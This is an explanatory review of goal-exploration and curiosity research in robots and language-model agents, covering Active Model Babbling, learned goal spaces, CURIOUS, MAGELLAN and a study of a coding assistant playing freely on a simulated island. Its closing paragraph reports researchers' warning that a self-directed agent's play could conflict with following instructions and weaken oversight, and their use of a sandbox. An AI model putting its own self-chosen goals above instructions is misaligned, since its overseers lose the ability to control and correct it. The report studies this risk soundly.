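Changing how the agent alters stored movements had an even larger effect than learning progress. Suppose the arm has a stored movement that grasps the stick and swings it to the left, and the agent now wants the stick further left. If the agent adds random noise to the whole movement, the gripper's path shifts slightly from the start and the gripper closes beside the handle, so the agent learns nothing about the stick from that rollout.

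The 2022 version of AMB avoids this with what Forestier and colleagues call a stepping-stone preserving mutation. The agent looks up when the target object started to move in the stored rollout, keeps the arm's movement unchanged up to that moment, and adds noise only to the rest. Each joint of the simulated arm has five parameters that act one after another, so the agent can keep the early ones and change the later ones. If the target is the stick, the arm grasps it as before and then tries a different swing. If the target is a toy, the arm also repeats the part in which the stick reaches the toy. Forestier and colleagues compare the idea to Go-Explore, a reinforcement learning method that first returns to a promising situation and then explores from there.

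In the simulated arm setting, agents that altered the whole movement moved the stick in 7 per cent of the rollouts in which they tried to move it. With the new mutation, they moved it in 95 per cent. For the toy, the rate rose from 0.9 to 53 per cent. Across 100 runs, the new mutation raised median coverage of the stick's grid from 13 to 62 per cent. For the toy, it raised median coverage from 0 to 3 per cent and coverage in the best run from 0.5 to 60 per cent.

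AMB's lead over the flat agent nearly disappears when both alter movements in the same way. The flat agent and AMB without the new mutation both altered whole movements, and they covered 11 and 13 per cent of the stick's grid respectively. Forestier and colleagues credit AMB's lead to its separate goal spaces. These still play a part, because the mutation requires a single target object, and a goal that covers all objects at once doesn't have one. In this setting, the main contribution of separate goal spaces may be to make the mutation possible.

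The robot results suggest that using a single goal space can also hinder exploration in itself. The flat agent reached 0.1 per cent of the left joystick's cells, while the random agent reached 4.7 per cent. Neither agent had the new mutation, so its absence cannot explain the difference. A likely reason is that a flat goal on the robot is a list of 310 numbers, many of them about objects the robot cannot affect. The stored rollout that best matches such a list may do so for reasons unrelated to the joystick.

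Whether goals were final positions or whole paths mattered less. With the simulated arm, agents with final positions as goals covered slightly more of the stick's grid. Their median coverage for the toy was similar, but their results varied more from run to run (a standard deviation of 17 percentage points against 8.6). Agents with whole paths as goals tried more varied movements and so discovered the toy more often, but explored it more slowly afterwards.

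### Limits of the experiments

Even with AMB, most simulated runs achieved little with the magnetic toy. The median run reached 3 per cent of the toy's cells, and at least a quarter of runs reached practically none. An example map in the 2022 version shows an agent that carried both toys to many parts of the reachable area. Forestier and colleagues write that other runs looked very similar, but this contradicts their medians for the magnetic toy.

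Forestier and colleagues also say the method needs little data. It used between 20,000 and 100,000 rollouts, whereas a study that used MAP-Elites to teach a six-legged robot to walk needed 40 million. The two tasks are too different for this to show which algorithm learns faster. Their comparison with deep reinforcement learning has a further problem, because it compares rollouts with single time steps. They cite an agent that needed 2 million steps in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but their own Minecraft agent used 40,000 rollouts of 40 steps each, or 1.6 million steps. Their claim that the method needs little computing power is easier to accept. The whole robot experiment ran on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, because the agent only has to search a list of stored rollouts.

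The starting conditions also made the tasks easier. In the simulated arm setting, every object returned to its place after each rollout. In the real-robot setting, every object did except the toy robot and the ball, which stayed where they were. A stored movement that had once reached a joystick could therefore reach it again. Forestier and colleagues expect their agents to do worse if the starting situation varies so much that only a few goals are achievable each time, because AMB chooses goals without using the current situation.

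Before learning began, engineers decided what counted as an object, supplied the system that tracked each one, and defined a goal space for it. The agents discovered which objects they could control and how to use some of them on others, but they did not have to discover that the scene contained separate objects. Later researchers tried to remove this dependence on engineers by having agents learn their goal spaces from images.

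## Learned goals, automated discovery and language-model agents, 2018 to 2026

### Goal spaces learned from images

In *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018), Péré, Sigaud and colleagues built what they describe as the first goal exploration system to learn its goal space instead of receiving it from an engineer. The agent controls a simulated arm with seven joints that can move a ball. Before the arm moves, the agent trains an autoencoder on images of 70 by 70 pixels that show the ball in random positions, without the arm. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then redraws the image from that list. Only the ball's position differs between images, so the list has to encode the position in some form.

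These lists become the goal space. To set a goal, the agent samples a list similar to those it obtained from the images. It then finds the stored rollout whose final image has the closest list and tries an altered version of that rollout's policy. It picks goals at random, without using learning progress.

Péré and colleagues tried several compression methods, some much older than deep learning, and compared the resulting agents with one that received the ball's true coordinates. All but one method led to exploration about as good as that agent's, or better. In one pair of example runs, the agent with learned goals found about 2,400 policies that moved the ball, while the agent with true coordinates found about 1,600.

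A learned description of the ball beat the correct one, which Péré and colleagues attribute to goals that were out of reach. The training images showed the ball anywhere in a square, while the arm could only move it within a disc inside that square, and the lists used ten numbers to describe a position that needs two. Both choices made unreachable goals more common, and these push the search towards the edge of what the arm can do. When the lists had only two numbers, two of the methods did worse on the ball task. The result shows that learned goals can work, but not that they describe the scene better than an engineer would.

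The agent also had a lot of help, because someone moved the ball all over the scene for it to watch, there was only one object, and the goal space stayed fixed once exploration began. With several objects, a single list would mix them together, the problem that held back the flat agent in the tool-use experiments. Later in 2018, Adrien Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer used a type of autoencoder designed to give each feature of the scene its own numbers, so the agent can again set goals for one thing at a time.

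### Exploring chemical and simulated systems

Learned goal spaces are useful in science because researchers often don't know in advance which features of a system are worth measuring. Péré and colleagues describe their robot as an experimenter who controls some factors but not others and records what happens. The same description can apply to a system without a body, where the policy is a recipe and the rollout is a laboratory experiment.

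Jonathan Grizou and colleagues, in *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior* (2020), let a chemistry robot choose goals for the movement of oil droplets in water. This produced about ten times as much variety as a random search with the same number of experiments. The droplets also reacted sharply to small changes in temperature.

Gautier Hamon and colleagues, including Oudeyer, applied the method to cellular automata in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (2025). A cellular automaton is a grid whose cells all update by the same local rule. The search selects a target position for a pattern, takes the stored rule and starting pattern that came closest to it, and adjusts both with obstacles present. It found patterns that move, hold together and get past obstacles, including under disturbances not used in the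 search. In the same year, Mayalen Etcheverry and colleagues used goal exploration to map the stable states that models of gene networks can reach.

These uses suit the method better than robotics does in one respect. A robot's owner usually wants it to do something in particular, so a varied collection of behaviours is only a means to that end, whereas in an unfamiliar chemical system the collection is itself the result. People still choose the instruments and the factors the search may vary, and decide which findings matter.

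### One network instead of stored movements

In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) argue that agents that reuse stored movements cope badly when the starting situation varies. Their agent controls a simulated arm at a table with two cubes in random positions, so a stored movement that once picked up a cube will usually miss it the next time.

CURIOUS trains a single neural network for all its goals, which are of four kinds: reaching a point with the gripper, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, placing a cube at a point in space, and stacking one cube on another. The network takes as input the current situation, a label for the kind of goal, and a list with separate slots for each kind's target, with unused slots set to zero. It computes each small movement from the current observation, so the gripper can follow a cube to a new position.

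The agent relabels old attempts with new goals, as in Hindsight Experience Replay, but it can also change the kind of goal. For example, an attempt at stacking that only pushed the cube becomes training data for pushing. The agent uses learning progress to choose both which kind of goal to practise next and which kind to train on using stored attempts.

To measure progress, the agent tests itself in a tenth of its episodes (an episode is one rollout) and records success or failure. Its competence at a kind of goal is its success rate over the last 300 tests of that kind, and progress is the change since the previous 300. With N kinds of goal, it picks kind i with probability

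0.4 ÷ N + 0.6 × |progress on i| ÷ (sum of |progress| over all kinds).

CURIOUS thus returns to the absolute value of progress, which SAGG-RIAC used and Active Model Babbling dropped. This matters more for a network than for a list of stored movements, because training a network on one skill can overwrite another. In one run, the agent's competence at placing the cube fell after about 80,000 episodes. The fall counted as progress, so the agent went back to practising that skill. Colas and colleagues tested this more carefully by shifting the perceived position of one cube partway through training. Agents that followed progress took 43,000 episodes to regain 95 per cent of their earlier performance, while agents that chose at random took 78,000.

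Sharing one network also sped up learning. In a test with four achievable kinds of goal and four impossible ones, a single network with random goal choice learned the achievable goals in about 250,000 episodes, while separate networks for each kind needed about 450,000. An agent that had to meet goals of every kind at once learned nothing, because the gripper can't be at one point while it places a cube at another. Choosing goals by learning progress helped more as Colas and colleagues added impossible goals, which fits Forestier and colleagues' results with distractors.

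Training was slow, with each trial taking around 20 hours on 19 processors. The roughly 130 trials in the paper add up to 5.6 processor-years. The physical robot in the 2022 experiment needed only a Raspberry Pi 3, but the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison of speed. Colas and colleagues did not run a population-based agent on theirs, so they support their claim of better generalisation with a sound argument and with success in a task with varied starting positions, but not with a direct test.

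In CURIOUS, engineers still defined the four kinds of goal and the test for success in each. Colas and colleagues report that the method scaled to at least ten achievable kinds in quick tests, but they expect it to fail with many more.

### Goals in language

Whether an engineer defines the goal space or the agent learns it from observed states, the agent can only choose goals "within the distribution of known effects", according to a project description from ANR, the French national research funding agency. The arm in Péré and colleagues' work, for example, could aim only at scenes like those in its training images. The description gives this limit as a reason to use language, since a sentence can combine familiar words in new ways to describe something that has never happened.

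Cédric Colas and colleagues, in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), used a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text) to propose goals, describe what the agent had achieved and judge whether it had succeeded. This removed the hand-written goal space, but language allows a huge number of goals, so the agent now has to decide which are worth practicing.

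Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) explain in *MAGELLAN* why the usual measures of learning progress work poorly here. An agent with 25,000 goals and 500,000 episodes can try each goal only 20 times if it spreads its practice evenly, which is too few to tell a 20 per cent success rate from a 30 per cent one. If it updates its estimate for a goal only when it tries that goal, it also misses transfer, where practice on one goal improves performance on another. Retesting every goal regularly would capture transfer, but one attempt at each takes 25,000 episodes. The remaining option is to measure progress for groups of goals, as CURIOUS and Active Model Babbling do, but this requires an expert to define the groups and hides differences within a group and transfer between groups.

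MAGELLAN replaces these separate records with a prediction. The agent is itself a small language model, and a second version of the same model learns to estimate the agent's chance of success. It reads a goal, which consists of an instruction and a description of the starting scene, and a small network on top converts its internal representation into a probability. The training data are the agent's recent goals, each with a record of success or failure. The system also keeps earlier copies of the predictor, and computes

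progress on g = |predicted success at g now − success at g predicted by an earlier copy|.

When the agent gets better at growing one plant, the predictor raises its estimate for that goal and for similar goals, because their descriptions have similar internal representations. If the estimate for a plant the agent has never tried to grow rises from 0.2 to 0.5, progress on that goal counts as 0.3. The agent then picks goals in proportion to progress, except for a share picked at random, which falls from 100 to 20 per cent.

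### How well the predictions work

Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a text game they designed for the purpose. The player moves between objects, picks them up and combines them. Water makes plants grow, plants feed herbivores, and herbivores feed carnivores, so an instruction to grow a lion is impossible if the scene contains no water. The game has about 20 million combinations of instruction and scene. The main experiment used 25,000 of them, of which 80 per cent were impossible and only 0.1 per cent (about 25) involved growing a carnivore.

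The MAGELLAN paper compared its method with an agent that chose goals at random, an agent that measured progress on each goal separately, and an agent that measured progress on groups of goals defined by experts. Each ran eight times for 500,000 episodes. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined groups to reach a success rate of 90 per cent on every type of goal. The agent that measured progress on each goal separately never mastered the goals involving carnivores.

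The agent with expert groups learned even faster than the one using MAGELLAN, although the paper's abstract calls MAGELLAN the only method that let the agent master the whole goal space. The experts had put all the impossible goals into a separate group, so the agent with these groups could dismiss 20,000 goals after sampling a few. The agent using MAGELLAN had to learn from experience which goals were impossible. In the earlier robot experiments, the main benefit of learning progress was that it let robots identify such goals without help, so MAGELLAN is the more relevant result for an agent in an unfamiliar setting.

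Gaven and colleagues also checked the predictions on goals absent from training. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of goal | Share of all goals | MAGELLAN | Goal by goal | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 16% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
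| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The goal-by-goal method assigns a success rate of zero to any goal it has not tried. It scores perfectly on carnivores only because its agent never learned to grow them. MAGELLAN's predictions are almost exact for easy goals but much worse for carnivores, the hardest type. This is a weakness because the agent most needs to notice progress on hard goals. It matters less if the current and earlier predictors make similar errors, since these cancel out when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

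In a further test, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals partway through training. When the agent was still learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new goals and did as well as the expert groups. The expert groups found the next learnable goals sooner when the agent was making no progress on any goal, because MAGELLAN then had nothing to carry over.

The experiments used a language model with 248 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a game whose goals fall into clearly separated families. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising their findings to open-ended learning in the real world. The agent also chose which goals to practise from a list supplied by the experimenters, rather than inventing its own.

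### Whether the agents choose their own goals

Agents in this line of research are usually called autotelic, meaning that they generate and pursue their own goals. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) object that in such systems "an engineered signal or generator still defines developmental progress", and they give learning progress as one example. They wanted to see what a capable agent does when nobody supplies such a measure.

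They gave a commercial coding assistant, running on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, control of a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The first message was "Begin", and whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue. The island and the conversation reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes. Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours there. They built towers, climbed hills, laid out constellations and bowled the rock at cubes. Six of them discovered that a cube flies much higher when the agent throws it in mid-jump, which the island's designers had not known.

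Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents four tasks and compared them with 13 newcomers that had the same instructions but empty notes. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers in an hour, compared with two of the newcomers. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point of the island, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. The groups did not clearly differ in the height of their tallest tower, and two experienced agents did worse than every newcomer.

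The language model did not change, so all the learning was in the notes. When the researchers deleted one agent's notes on making extra cubes by throwing the rock, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores stayed the same. Another agent had wrongly noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers once that note was gone.

This is good evidence that undirected activity can teach an agent something useful, but weaker evidence that the agents had no engineered signal, because their instructions included a file stating that they were naturally curious, got bored easily and loved exploring. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without that file, but they tested skills only in agents that had it. The agents had a description of a curious character instead of a formula for curiosity, and the model had learned from human writing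 what such a character does.

The experiment also did not compare free play with practice guided by learning progress. One agent spent 25 sessions in a row drawing shapes on the ground and never learned to climb. Using learning progress to choose goals is meant to prevent agents from getting stuck on one activity like this.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, take almost the opposite view. One of them is Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 proposed rewarding progress in prediction. They argue that an agent is curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions as it acts, chooses actions because it expects to learn from them, and keeps what it has learned after its immediate context is gone. Open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to decide for itself what to investigate. Their definition therefore requires something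 like the signal that Cloos and colleagues object to.

The island agents meet part of this standard. Amayuelas and colleagues propose testing retention by wiping an agent's stored memory and checking whether its improvement disappears. Deleting the notes comes close to such a test. Some of the agents' actions were also deliberate experiments. One agent noticed that a block thrown in mid-jump went unusually far, predicted that a block thrown while falling would go less far, and confirmed it. But Cloos and colleagues did not test whether expected learning guided the agents' choices in general.

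Research on goal exploration has the reverse problem, because its agents select goals by expected learning but people define the range of goals. Amayuelas and colleagues say that work on autotelic agents covers parts of the problem. They similarly judge that WorldLLM, a system Oudeyer co-developed in which a language model revises written hypotheses about its environment, meets their first four conditions but not the fifth, since people specified the space of hypotheses. They also note that WorldLLM worked best when it sought out prediction errors, and that a version based on learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

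Oudeyer and his co-authors acknowledge that their agents don't start from nothing. Forestier and colleagues note in a footnote that all existing work fixes the mathematical operations for building goals in advance, though an agent could in principle learn them. Colas and colleagues call their hand-written goals scaffolding. They summarize the instruction to such an agent as "do whatever you want, but be curious", which is close to the instruction for agents in the file on the island.

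The objection is therefore correct about the engineering, but children may not meet its standard either. If the learning-progress hypothesis is right, a child chooses what to play with but does not decide to find progress rewarding. An agent that follows learning progress makes a similar choice within a narrower range. That range is the more practical limit, and in MAGELLAN it was still a list written by people.

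Cloos and colleagues warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and could weaken the oversight that keeps agents controllable. They recommend extra monitoring and containment while an agent plays, and they ran their own agents in a sandbox without internet access.
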